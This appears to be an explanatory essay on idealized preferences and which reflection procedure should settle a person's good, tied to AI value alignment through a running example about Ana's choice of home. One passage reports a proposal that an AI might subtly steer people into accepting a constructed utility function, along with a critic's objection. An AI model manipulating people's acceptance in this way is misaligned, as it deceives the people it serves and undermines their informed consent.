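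Ana's family can fix the problem by specifying an order. This is harder with full information, because someone would have to put every fact and experience in order, and there may be no reason to prefer one of the many possible orders. A reader of *Against utilitarianism* suggests accepting that if some of the closest informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for the person.

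Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts both make any statement about what would happen in an impossible situation trivially true. If Rosati is right that a fully informed adviser is impossible, then "Ana's adviser would want her to take the house" and "Ana's adviser would want her to take the flat" would both be true, and no evidence about Ana could help us choose between them.

Some people hope that all reasonable procedures for reflection would eventually agree. They argue that deferring to reflection makes sense whether or not the procedures agree. If they do, a person who ignores their answer misses out, and if they don't, the person loses nothing by deferring. The second half of this argument assumes that the person has no firm values already. An altruist who defers to a procedure that happens to include reading a particular novel could give up something she cares about deeply for a result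 that a different procedure would have reversed.

### Living without a single answer

Suppose Ana is also considering a third home, next to a quarry. Her family lists 20 reasonable ways for her to reflect. She would choose the flat after 12 of them, the house after 8 and the quarry home after none. There are at least three ways to use this result without treating it as a single answer.

Her family could choose to act only where the outcomes agree. Yudkowsky has recommended that AI do the same, acting only where people's extrapolated wishes are coherent. In her case, this approach would rule out the quarry home. Carlsmith similarly thinks that hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can call that a mistake even if those versions disagree about much else.

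This reply gives no answer where the outcomes differ, including Ana's choice between the house and the flat. Somebody also has to decide which ways of reflecting belong on the list, and whether 19 out of 20 would count as agreement. Some critics doubt that people's extrapolated wishes would match on much that matters. If the critics are right, an AI that followed this rule would rarely act.

Her family could instead accept any result from a good range. One defender of extrapolated volition imagines a thousand copies of a thoughtful person living together in comfort and discussing what an AI should do until a large majority supports a plan. Small differences at the start might lead to very different plans. The defender would still be happy to let one such discussion, picked at random, decide the future, because the likely results all seem much better than, say, a world full of paperclips.

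Anyone who accepts the draw can't call its result *the* thing the person would want, since a different result would have had an equal claim. They also need a reason to think that the whole range of results is good by the values they hold now. Horne doesn't object to flipping a coin between two equally appealing cereals, but he thinks it is too casual a way to choose between whole lives. If Ana drew one of the 20 results at random, she would have a 40% chance of ending up in the house, and she might fairly ask why that draw should bind her.

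A third possibility is to use moderate reflection instead of unlimited reflection. Ana might have ten times as much time to think and ten times as much information. Supporters compare reflection to walking down into a valley. From a distance the way down looks obvious, but the valley floor has many small hollows, and a walker who tries to find the lowest point could end up in any of them. Moderate reflection might therefore point people in a consistent direction even if unlimited reflection has no single end point.

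Stopping reflection early means giving up whatever corrections further thought would have made. Somebody also has to choose the stopping point. Carlsmith complains that whenever he imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, he wonders why he shouldn't ask for a hundred copies and a billion years.

Researchers could at least have people spend a week reflecting on the same material in different orders, and measure how often their verdicts differ. Given Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results, it would be risky to assume that a week, or even ten weeks, is enough to make the verdicts agree.

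## Whether facts can settle which procedure counts

Suppose Ana's family could use a perfect world model to predict her verdict after any procedure that anyone can describe, and to answer any other descriptive question, such as how much she would regret each home. They would still want to know which verdict should guide them, and philosophers disagree about whether any fact could settle that.

### Why anyone would clean a watch

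In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argued that idealizing subjectivists have trouble justifying any idealization. His main example is a watch owner who replaces the battery because a working watch is more likely to show the right time. If the watch determined what time it was, a flat battery could never make it wrong, and the owner would not have that reason to replace the battery.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

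1. A theory that gives authority to idealized attitudes, instead of the attitudes people already have, needs a reason for the change. Without one, the change is ad hoc.
2. The natural reason to improve a procedure is that the improved version tracks an independent truth more reliably.
3. According to idealizing subjectivism, there is no independent truth about what is good for Ana. Her idealized verdict makes the flat good for her.
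4. Idealizing subjectivists therefore can't use the natural reason.
5. The other reasons they might give fail as well.

Someone who believes in objective value can accept premises 1 to 3 and still idealize, because they treat Ana's verdict as evidence of what is valuable, just as a watch's reading is evidence of the time. Whether subjectivists can do the same depends largely on premise 5.

Subjectivists might defend idealization by saying that it produces more believable answers, as in the case of Alfred and his robot puppy. Enoch replies that somebody could construct many theories with believable answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. He also thinks that subjectivists start from a concern with people as they are. They want a person's good to engage her, and they want her reasons to be able to move her. In his view, they would have kept to actual attitudes if the results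 had been acceptable, and they added idealization to fix the results that weren't.

Another possible reason is that people already trust their wants more when they are well informed. Enoch answers that they trust these wants more because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that value does not depend on them and that informed people see it better.

Enoch makes one exception, for *revisionary* theorists, who hold that ordinary thinking about value is partly confused and propose a replacement that keeps the useful parts. He concedes that they are in a better position to defend idealizing. This exception matters a lot because Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their accounts in that spirit.

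### Wanting the thing as it really is

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) offers subjectivists a reason to idealize that Enoch had not considered. Sobel agrees that an idealization procedure should track something independent of the verdict, but says that it should track what the option would be like, and not necessarily the option's value.

Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, so in a sense she doesn't want the marriage she would get. He borrows the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's idea of a person with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of each option. Subjectivists who say that wanting a thing makes it good for someone can naturally add that she must want the thing as it really is.

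He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream flavour somebody likes best. The tester might vary the order of the flavours, make sure the taster is equally hungry for each one and have them rinse their mouth in between. Each step gives the taster a more accurate impression of the flavours. The tester can do this without any view about which flavour the taster ought to prefer, so improving a procedure doesn't require an independent right answer about the favourite.

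Sobel also doubts that subjectivists idealize in order to get answers they already believe. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, and someone who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to know.

Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel seems to show that a subjectivist can have a reason to inform people before asking what they want. Whether this reason also favors one procedure over its rivals is a separate question.

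Accuracy settles some choices of procedure. A month of driving gives Ana a more accurate impression of the commute than a number on a fact sheet, and a normal month gives her a more accurate one than a month of temporary roadworks. Other choices remain open. Suppose the taster in the ice cream test prefers chocolate when hungry and lemon sorbet when full. Keeping the taster's hunger constant makes the comparison fair, but the tester still has to decide how hungry the taster should be. Accuracy doesn't settle that, because the taster tastes both flavours accurately whether hungry or full.

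The order of Ana's two months causes the same difficulty, since both orders might inform her equally well but produce opposite verdicts. Sobel's reason also doesn't support changes that leave people no better informed. Harriet may have a perfectly accurate picture of her co-worker's suffering, so a procedure that removes her sadistic desire needs a different defence.

Sobel accepts that a procedure loses this rationale to the extent that it can't forecast perfectly. This is a serious concession, because he had earlier doubted whether one adviser could appreciate every possible life.

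The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked the different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. He thinks that subjectivism's central idea does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right, Enoch is wrong to treat actual attitudes as the natural starting point. But using that idea to choose one procedure for Ana would require stating it exactly. Subjectivists usually say that a person's good must fit her, resonate with her, or not be alien to her. Ana's present love of space fits her, and so would the liking for small flats that she might acquire during the trial. Some critics doubt that anyone has stated the idea clearly enough for it to support subjectivism at all.

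### Keeping to the wants people have

If idealization is so hard to justify, subjectivists could drop it. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, gives authority only to a person's actual *intrinsic* desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. This view can handle Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that he thinks contains gin but that contains petrol. Nothing is wrong with his desire for gin. He only needs to know what is in the bottle, so nobody has to ask what an improved version of him would want.

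Hubin treats disappointment as evidence about desires a person already had. If Ana moves into the house and is miserable, this suggests that she never wanted that life for its own sake. Her family would then only need to find out what Ana wants for its own sake and which home would give her more of it. Both questions are descriptive, although Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows how hard the first is to answer from behaviour.

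This view handles Alfred's case very well, but it has more trouble with things a person has never thought of wanting. Sobel imagines a case in which he would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Hubin could say that Sobel already wants to eat things that taste good. It is less plausible that everyone who comes to love a religion or a country already wanted some more general thing that it provides.

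Some subjectivists respond by counting the attitudes a person would have while living with an outcome. Sobel would like the pineapple as he ate it, so it would be good for him, and no ideal adviser is needed. But if Ana would grow attached to either the house or the flat, she would favour whichever she was living in, and her family would need some way to compare the two attitudes.

Enoch thinks that giving authority to actual desires leads to hopeless results, and he asks Hubin why intrinsic desires should count when others don't. Counting only intrinsic desires needs a justification just as idealization does. Sobel replies that if all actual desires counted equally, they would include uninformed desires and desires that people wish they didn't have. A theory that gives such desires authority can hardly claim to keep a person's good from being alien to her. Most people don't feel alienated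 from what they would want if they knew more. Sobel points out that it would be odd to avoid asking locals about restaurants for fear of acquiring alien desires.

He is probably right that actual attitudes have no special claim to be the default. "Ask Ana today and change nothing" is another option on the family's list, and they would need a reason to choose it over the others.

### What full information leaves undecided

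Full information looks like the best candidate for a privileged procedure, and Carlsmith sees the appeal. If a person knows everything, and there are no independent facts about value, she has nothing left to learn and so no reason to delay a decision in order to learn more.

But he argues that full information wouldn't settle her conflicts between basic values. He starts from a view that many subjectivists share with the philosopher David Hume, that people can learn from facts how to get what they want but not what to want for its own sake. If they can't learn what to want from a few facts, adding the rest won't help. Ana could know exactly how many evenings the commute would take up and how much her mother would enjoy the spare room, and she would still have to weigh the evenings against the room. Learning all this might *cause* her to stop feeling torn, but it wouldn't show that she had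 resolved the conflict correctly.

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that wants only to make paperclips. If Clippy's programmers wrote this goal in one place in its code, they could make the robot much more knowledgeable and then check that the goal was still there. They could find out what Clippy values by reading the code, without an idealization procedure. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such place in their minds, and that their beliefs, values and habits are tangled together. Idealizing subjectivists use the procedure to turn this tangle into a coherent set of values. They can't also require the procedure to leave the person's values unchanged, since on their view its output decides what those values are.

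One way to specify the procedure further is *reflective equilibrium*, which many philosophers recommend. A person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Somebody has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong reaction to a case. One suggestion is to copy whatever balance works in the sciences, where there is a truth to check it against. Carlsmith asks why this balance should carry over to values. Scientists may favour simple theories because the truth has often turned out to be simple, but a subjectivist doesn't think there is an independent truth about values for a principle to match.

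Even if all the procedures agreed, that might not settle the matter. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self could be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. If he would become such a person under certain conditions, that is another fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it.

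Much of this argument depends on Hume's view. Some philosophers think that certain wants are irrational in themselves, however well informed the person is. They might say this of someone who doesn't care at all about agony that will happen on a future Tuesday. They could add to full information a requirement that rules out such wants, and this might resolve more conflicts. But the requirement is about how people should value things, so the facts alone would still not have resolved them.

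### Railton's definition

*Naturalists* about value hold that facts about what is good for someone are natural facts, the kind that psychology and biology study. On this view, a fact about Ana's psychology could also be the fact about what is good for her, and the family would not need a second kind of fact. Railton, who gave the example of Lonnie, the ill traveller who wanted milk, is a naturalist. He proposes to define a person's good as what that person's fully informed self would advise.

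Railton doesn't claim that ordinary speakers have this definition in mind when they say "good for you". His proposal can be understood like the chemical definition of water as H2O, since people talked about water for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry. He defends the definition by arguing that it makes the concept useful. It explains how Lonnie can be wrong about his own good. It also keeps a link between the good and the person, because Railton thinks it would be "intolerably alienated" to call something good for people who would not find it at all attractive even if they were rational and aware.

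The definition can also help explain behaviour. Suppose Lonnie can't find any milk, drinks something clear instead and feels better. The next time he is ill abroad, he may want clear fluids from the start. Railton thinks people's wants often change through trial and error like this, and that what is good for them helps explain the direction of the change.

On a naturalist view, facts can help decide which procedure counts. People who decide where to live after a two-month trial might usually still be content five years later, while those who decide from a fact sheet might often move again. If so, a definition based on the trial would explain more about how people's lives go, and a naturalist would have evidence for preferring it.

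But the result depends on what we want to explain. Verdicts after a trial might best predict whether people are content with their homes, while verdicts after a week of family discussion might best predict whether they stay close to their relatives. A naturalist can reply that we use the concept of a person's good for several purposes, and that the best definition serves them well overall. But someone has to decide how much each purpose matters, and we can't settle that by explanatory success without an account of which explanations matter most.

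### The objection that definitions miss the point

*Non-naturalists* think that any such definition leaves out what people wanted to know. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that whatever natural property a thing has, people can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Ana's sister might accept that a fully informed Ana would recommend the flat and still wonder whether the flat is good for Ana. She doesn't sound confused, as she would if she asked whether a bachelor was married.

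Derek Parfit developed this line of thought in *On What Matters* (2011). He imagined someone in a burning hotel who could survive only by jumping into a canal. She might know that jumping would best fulfil her fully informed desires. But the thought that she ought to jump seemed to Parfit to be about something very different, and he concluded that a fact about what she ought to do could not be a fact about her desires.

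Enoch shares this conclusion. As Manne and Sobel explain, he defends *robust realism*, the view that there are normative truths beyond all the natural facts, and that normative claims describe those truths as well as expressing attitudes.

Naturalists answer that people can sensibly question an identity even when it is true. Someone who has never studied physics can ask whether heat is the motion of molecules. The open question shows that people have two concepts, but both may apply to the same property. Parfit thought the comparison failed. "Heat" already meant something like "whatever property melts ice and burns skin", which left a gap for physicists to fill, and he saw no such gap in the concept of what someone ought to do. Railton could say that "good for her" does have a gap, since it means something like "whatever it is about her life that does these jobs". The dispute depends mainly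 on whether these concepts have such a gap, and neither side has a test that the other accepts.

If robust realism is true, there would be an answer for Ana's family to find. The trial might be objectively better than the fact sheet, for example. But a model that predicts only natural facts would not contain that answer, so the family would need moral reasoning to find it. Enoch argues that anyone who seriously deliberates has to assume there are normative truths to find, and that this justifies believing in them. Critics reply that deliberation may require this belief even if it is false. They also point out that successful predictions have given us reason to trust scientists' assumptions, and that deliberation has no comparable record.

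### What "irreducibly normative" would mean

A claim is *irreducibly normative* if it concerns what someone should do or value, and no descriptive claim, however detailed, states the same fact. Normative facts can still depend on descriptive ones. If Ana's family should help her get the flat, then the family of somebody exactly like her, in the same circumstances, should do the same. Both naturalists and non-naturalists can accept this dependence.

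People sometimes confuse irreducibility with the weaker claim that a forecast of Ana's verdict doesn't logically imply what her family should do. The inference needs another premise, such as "Ana's family should follow her verdict after the trial". A naturalist can accept this and still hold that the premise states a natural fact. Deducing facts about water from facts about H2O also requires the premise that water is H2O, which is itself a natural fact.

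Most arguments about idealized preferences support the weaker claim at best. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether other natural facts could fill the gap. *Why idealize?* challenges subjectivists to explain their choice of attitudes, which they might fail to do even if every normative fact were natural. If Hume was right, Carlsmith's argument shows that more information won't supply the missing premise to somebody with conflicting values. But he thinks people fill the gap by choosing, and he doesn't infer that an extra kind of fact fills it.

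Moore's and Parfit's arguments aim to show that normative facts are irreducible. They succeed only if a difference between two concepts can reveal a difference between two facts, and the example of heat shows that it doesn't always. The family therefore has good reason to think that it can't work out what to do from any list of verdicts without a normative premise. Whether that premise is irreducibly normative remains an open question.

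### Every measurement needs a definition

Someone might say that this isn't peculiar to preferences, because other measurements also require somebody to choose a definition before the facts can settle the answer. Before statisticians can measure unemployment, they have to decide whether to count people who have given up looking for work. Even the length of Ana's commute depends on whether she starts the clock at her front door or in the car.

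This is a good reply to the objection that counterfactual verdicts are unscientific merely because somebody has to choose the procedure. Once a trial is fully specified, the verdict Ana would reach, or at least its probability, is as definite as a town's unemployment rate, although it may be much harder to find out.

The fact that a procedure would produce a certain verdict doesn't show that the verdict should guide anyone. Suppose a government promises extra money to every town with unemployment above 6%, and one town has 5% under a narrow definition and 7% under a broad one. Both figures are correct, so officials need a reason to use one rather than the other, and a good reason would concern which people the money ought to help.

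Many choices in physics also make less difference than this one. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers always show the same room as warmer, and anyone can convert one reading into the other. But the fact sheet and the trial give different answers about which home Ana would choose, and no conversion could reconcile them.

Scientists do sometimes discover that one definition is better than its rivals. Thermometers filled with different liquids can disagree slightly, even if they match at the freezing and boiling points of water. Physicists now define temperature without reference to any particular liquid, partly because this definition fits laws that hold for all substances. A naturalist might hope that one idealization procedure will similarly fit general regularities about human lives, which would make it the better concept for explaining them. The family would still need Railton's further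 step, that the concept that best explains human lives also identifies what is good for Ana. They would also need some reason to act on what is good for her.

Großmann (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, between the *normative* problem of deciding what an AI system's target should be and the *epistemic* problem of finding out what people want and what an action would lead to. A better forecast of Ana's verdict would help only with the epistemic problem.

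Großmann adds a *dynamic* problem. The target can change over time, partly because of what AI systems do. If Ana's AI assistant spends a year recommending articles about city life, she may become more likely to choose the flat. A world model could predict the change and trace it to the assistant, but her family would still have to decide whether her new verdict has more or less authority than the old one.

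Großmann concludes that alignment isn't well defined, because human intentions are contested, conflicting and changeable. The measurement comparison counts against the strongest version of that conclusion, because people can disagree about a target even when it is definite, as they do about definitions of unemployment. Großmann also accepts that designers can specify targets for narrow tasks.

Großmann argues more convincingly that a fair process would not remove the need for a value judgment. Some writers propose aligning AI with principles produced by such a process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. He finds this more plausible than assuming a correct set exists, but points out that somebody must then define a fair process. If Ana's relatives agreed to use whichever procedure they picked after a fair discussion, they would first have to decide whether her mother,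 who hopes to move into the spare room, gets a vote.

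## Letting a person's own preferences choose the procedure

Ana's family could ask her which procedure to use. If she trusts the two-month trial more than the fact sheet, they go by what she decides after the trial. This seems to turn the choice of procedure back into a question of fact. How she wants to make up her mind is a second-order preference, and a forecaster can look for evidence of it in what she says and how she made earlier big decisions.

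Carlsmith thinks this suits the spirit of subjectivism, but he sees three problems with relying on the second-order preferences that people actually have.

### Problems with actual endorsement

People's preferences about procedures can conflict. Suppose Ana thinks that big decisions should be made calmly, from a list of facts, which favours procedure A. She also thinks that nobody understands a life until they have lived it, which favours B. Her family can't resolve this by using the procedure she prefers, because she is torn between the two. Carlsmith compares this to asking a group that can't agree on a voting rule to choose one by voting under the best rule.

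A supporter might reply that Ana already has some way of settling such conflicts, even if she can't describe it, and a forecaster only has to work out what result it would give. Carlsmith thinks this infers a lot from people's habits. Ana would do something in every situation, but what she did might depend on the weather or her breakfast. An observer would have to decide which of her choices belonged to a plan and which were noise, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to decide this.

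It is also unclear why second-order preferences should outrank others. Most of us readily side with Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadistic desire because we dislike sadism. Suppose she instead felt sympathy for a co-worker her friends despised, and wished she were as hard-hearted as they are. Her second-order preference would then be to lose her sympathy, and far fewer people would want that preference to prevail. Carlsmith raises the same question about a person's wish for consistent preferences. It is one of many things she wants, so why should it eliminate the others? He suspects there is a good answer for consistency, but he doesn't give one.

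The third problem is that if Ana's present view of procedures settles which one is right, that view can never be mistaken. Yet people do find fault with their own methods. Ana might trust family discussions until she notices that she always ends up agreeing with her mother, and then doubt procedure C because of the conclusions it leads her to. Somebody else might want to fix his beliefs early and avoid all evidence against them. Most theorists would still give his idealized self more information, so they don't leave the choice of procedure to him.

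### Armstrong's method for combining preferences

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) discusses a research agenda by Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the theorem about irrational agents. Armstrong wants to combine a person's preferences, including the second-order ones, into a single *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a score. His method goes roughly like this:

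1. Find the person's *partial preferences*. These are comparisons she makes in her own mental picture of a situation, changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. For example, Ana might picture the same flat with and without a spare room.
2. Fill in the gaps with short hypothetical questions, too brief to sway her much.
3. Give each partial preference a weight that reflects how strongly she holds it.
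4. Let her second-order preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about.
5. Extend the partial preferences to situations she hasn't considered, and add them up using the weights.

The theorem doesn't rule out this method, because the method relies on what goes on in a person's mind as well as on her behaviour. But Armstrong says that treating these mental comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption that people choose to make, since the facts don't require it.

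Armstrong doesn't let second-order preferences automatically override first-order ones. In his example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. This is a sensible response to Carlsmith's worry about rank, but it requires a way to weigh the two kinds of preference against each other.

In a simplified version, suppose Ana's desire for space has a weight of 5 and her desire for free evenings has a weight of 4. The house gives her only the space, and the flat gives her only the evenings. She also wishes, fairly strongly, that she cared less about having a big home. If a wish that strong lowers the weight of space by 10%, to 4.5, the house still wins. If it lowers the weight by 50%, to 2.5, the flat wins. Ana may have no view about which percentage is right.

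Some people have views about how to combine preferences. A philosopher, for example, might want simple values to count for more. Armstrong lets such views change the method, but he first combines the views themselves by a standard method, because otherwise they could reinforce themselves. A preference for simple values is itself simple, so a method that gave simple values more weight would also give that preference more weight.

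The designers have to supply that standard method. According to the Future of Life Institute, it is "up to us" to build the right assumptions and synthesis process into the AI. Armstrong says the utility function is constructed rather than discovered, and rests on a few arbitrary choices. He expects designers to override some people's views about the method, which may be unavoidable because most people have never thought about the subject. He asks only that designers know when they are doing it. He also hopes that reasonable methods would all avoid disaster, even if their results differed.

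*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. It reports that working through the example suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. If the cleaner way favoured the flat and the original favoured the house, Ana's weights couldn't settle the choice, because the two methods would use them differently.

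Many people would also object to having a machine tell them what they really want, even if they liked the outcome. Armstrong suggests involving them in constructing the utility function. He also considers letting the AI subtly steer people towards accepting the result, if the result is fairly safe. A critic replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less. If the AI had steered people into accepting the result, their acceptance would also be little evidence of whether they endorsed the method.

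### Asking an improved Ana

If Ana's present endorsement might be mistaken, her family could ask which procedure she would endorse if she were better informed. But the fact sheet, the trial and the family discussion would each inform her differently, so the family would again have to choose among them. They could ask which one an even better informed Ana would choose, but then they would need a procedure for informing that Ana, and so on without end.

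They might try to stop this regress by looking for a procedure that approves of itself. Let E(r) be the procedure Ana would endorse after going through procedure r. A forecaster can predict E(r) in the same way as her choice of home, by changing the question on the card. Procedure r passes the test of self-approval if

E(r) = r

Here are three patterns that the forecaster might find:

| | Endorsed after A | Endorsed after B | Endorsed after C | Procedures that pass |
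|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | A | B | C | A, B and C |
| Pattern 2 | B | C | A | None |
| Pattern 3 | B | B | B | B |

In pattern 1, Ana reads the fact sheet, compares the figures and concludes that this was a sensible way to decide. After the trial, she thinks that nobody could learn what the drive is like from a fact sheet. After a week of discussion, she thinks that a home is a family matter and that deciding alone would have been selfish. All three procedures pass, even if they lead her to different homes. Christiano's equation for considered judgment had the same weakness, since more than one answer could satisfy it.

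Pattern 1 is a danger because a procedure can shape the standards a person later uses to judge it. If the trial makes Ana love the flat, she has a new reason to be glad she did the trial. Carlsmith points out that somebody who could brainwash a person into wanting only paperclips could probably also make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. He concludes that this kind of self-approval is too easy to produce.

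Failing the test may be more informative than passing it. If Ana looked back on the week of discussion as bullying, her family would have some reason to distrust procedure C. Her reaction wouldn't be conclusive, though, since people sometimes regret learning things that are true.

Pattern 3 looks much better for the family because Ana endorses the trial whichever way she reflects, but this result depends on which procedures are on the list. Suppose they add procedure D, a month with a charming estate agent who persuades everyone that he is the best guide to property. Ana would endorse D after going through it, so D would pass too. The family would probably want to exclude D as manipulation, but they would need a standard other than self-approval to do so.

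The family could stop somewhere between Ana's present view and an endless series of improved ones, but Carlsmith's worry about where to stop reflecting would apply here too.

### Replies that start from the actual person

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that people can assess their values without a standpoint outside them. She holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values and the non-normative facts. Some rules of inference are part of valuing anything at all. If Ana claimed that free evenings mattered most to her, knew that only the flat would give her any, and saw no reason at all to favour it, Street would doubt that Ana really valued free evenings.

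This helps with the problem of mistaken endorsement. If Ana cares above all about knowing what she is getting into, and the fact sheet can't give her that knowledge, then her preference for the fact sheet is a mistake by her own standards. The family can correct it without first imagining an ideal Ana. But her standards may also conflict or leave the choice between B and C open, and then they may not support any conclusion. Street also accepts that a perfectly consistent person with cruel aims might be making no mistake.

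Horne's reply deals with conflicts between idealized selves. Greenie, his imaginary environmentalist, has several fully informed selves who recommend different lives. Horne considers letting them vote by ranking the n options, with each self giving n − 1 points to its favourite, n − 2 to the next and so on. He thinks a system like this would probably produce a winner, perhaps one of the more moderate lives. But Greenie could rarely work out the result in time to act on it. She might also feel no motivation to follow it, because her selves could back the same option for incompatible reasons. This lack of motivation is a serious problem for a subjectivist, since subjectivism is supposed to keep people's reasons close to what moves them.

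He prefers to let the actual Greenie choose her ideal self. He thinks she should consider which one she would choose to be if she knew about all of them, and do what that self would want her to do. He compares this self to a trustee, who uses their own judgment on somebody's behalf rather than just following instructions. People already do something similar when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they dislike the person it would make them.

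Horne thinks Greenie is free to choose among the candidates as she likes. Someone might object that she shouldn't decide, since her ignorance was the reason for idealizing. Horne replies that the candidates are all already fully informed and consistent, so she settles only what idealization has left open. She need not pick the self most like her. She might look at the eco-terrorist and feel that she has found what she was looking for.

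Horne's answer assumes agreement on which selves count as ideal, but Ana's family is still arguing about what should go into the procedure. Nobody can introduce Greenie to all her ideal selves, so her choice among them is also counterfactual. Horne acknowledges that his solution works only if that choice would be determinate. If she would pick whichever of the marine biologist and the banker she met first, somebody would have to decide the order of introductions.

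### Improving in small steps

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests starting with a small improvement that a person already trusts, then letting the improved person choose the next one. The commenter is probably Christiano, since they mention their own 2012 post describing a similar process in detail.

Ana might begin with a good night's sleep. Once rested, she might decide to read the fact sheet, and then ask to spend a weekend in each home before committing to a month. At each stage, she approves the next step before taking it. This is a much better test than self-approval, in which she judges a procedure only after it has changed her. Brainwashing would fail this test because the present Ana would refuse it.

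Carlsmith finds an idealized version of himself easier to trust when the improvements are modest. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version that can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but is hardly cleverer than he is. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines letting the ghost make copies of itself, modify its mind and build a civilization. As the ghosts become stranger, he loses confidence that their values still have much to do with his.

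Many small steps can add up to a large change. If each step preserves 98% of what Ana cared about before it, 50 steps would preserve only about 36%. Each version of Ana would have approved the next step, but the first version might be horrified by the final one. The family could require the first version to approve every step, but this would give a veto to the version who knows least, and she may not understand what she is vetoing.

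The first step can also affect all the others. If Ana starts with the fact sheet, she may then ask for more figures, but if she starts by talking to her mother, she may then ask her aunts. The commenter admits that even the simplest improvements involve value judgments, because people have conflicting desires and an early step can change the balance between them. The commenter expects the method to become much less useful once it has fixed the most obvious and urgent problems. After that, somebody would again face hard questions about which improvements are best.

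Even so, this is probably the most useful of the three replies for someone in Ana's position. Few people would object to letting her sleep before she decides. When most of her starting points lead to the same next step, a forecaster could also predict that step with some confidence.

### The rule that the family would be following

Carlsmith concludes that a person has to make some of these choices without relying on what an idealized version of herself would choose. Suppose Ana accepts the rule "do whatever you would do with full information", and then acquires full information. The rule now amounts to "do whatever you would do in exactly your situation", which doesn't help her because she hasn't decided yet. He thinks idealized selves can advise her, but she chooses which of them to listen to, and that choice partly creates the values she will live by.

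That advice is for Ana. Her family can leave the choice to her while she can make it, but if they have to act without her, they can only predict what she would choose and decide whether to follow that prediction. To follow it, they need a rule such as "defer to Ana's own choice of procedure".

People with very different views could accept this rule. A subjectivist might like it because it starts from Ana's own attitudes. Someone who believes in objective value might think she usually knows best how she goes wrong. Others might consider it disrespectful to impose a way of deciding on an adult. Any of these would be a good reason to make deference the default, but each supports a normative claim.

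Ana's sister and brother could agree about what she endorses and still disagree about which procedure to use. They might agree that she endorses the fact sheet, that she would endorse the trial after doing it, and that she wants her family to respect her present choice. Her sister might conclude that they should use the fact sheet, while her brother might say that Ana always rushes big decisions and that they should wait for the trial. They disagree about how much authority her endorsement has, and another fact about what she endorses would not settle that.

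Ana might not accept the rule either. She could tell them to decide in whatever way is best for her, even if she would have picked a different way. If they defer to that wish, they have to choose the procedure themselves.

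## Acting when the choice of procedure is in doubt

Suppose Ana leaves the whole matter to her family, and they have to pick a home for her even though they don't agree on a procedure. They trust their forecasts, which put her chance of preferring the flat at 0.45 after reading the fact sheet (A), 0.80 after living in both homes (B), and 0.30 after a week of discussion (C). The six earlier buyers helped them reach the figure for B. The stakes are equal, so giving her the house when she would prefer the flat is as bad as the reverse mistake.

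The family could give each procedure a weight and take a weighted average of the three forecasts. If the stakes are equal, they should choose the flat if the average is above 0.5.

| | A | B | C | Average for the flat | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana prefers the flat | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.30 | | |
| Her brother's weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.517 | Flat |
| Her mother's weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.4625 | House |

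Ana's brother and mother agree on every forecast. They choose different homes only because her mother thinks a home is a family matter and gives the discussion half the weight.

Equal weights are less neutral than they look, because they depend on how the family counts procedures. Procedure C includes talks with relatives and talks with a critic. If somebody lists these as two procedures, each with a 0.30 chance of leading to the flat, then equal weights on all four procedures give 0.4625, the same as her mother's figure. A threshold may be easier to argue about than precise weights. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, the flat is favored as long as C has less than about 38% of the weight.

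### What the weights mean

Robust realists could hold that there is a fact about which procedure should guide the family. If there is, the weights can be degrees of belief. Her mother's weight of 0.50 then means she thinks the discussion has an even chance of being the right procedure. She may be overconfident, and a good argument should lead her to change that weight.

Philosophers study similar decisions under the name of moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) argues that there are distinctive norms for acting when one doesn't know which moral theory is true. If the theories measure value on a common scale, one can multiply the value each theory gives an action by the probability that the theory is true, and add up the results. Ana's family would do the same with procedures instead of theories.

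If there is no fact about which procedure is right, her mother can't be 50% sure that one of them is. Her weights are then a policy, which can be unfair or unwise but not inaccurate, like a decision to give the discussion two seats on a committee and the other procedures one each.

The arithmetic is the same whether the weights are beliefs or a policy, but the reasons for changing a weight differ. If the weights are beliefs, the family should look for arguments about which procedure is right, and might delay signing until they have heard more. The average of 0.517 is then the probability that the right procedure would lead to the flat. If the weights are a policy, the family has to decide what it cares about, such as how much say relatives should have in one another's lives, and the average is only a score. Either way, the average doesn't forecast what Ana will do, so no trial could test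 it, though many trials could show whether the 0.80 is well calibrated.

### Comparing strength of preference

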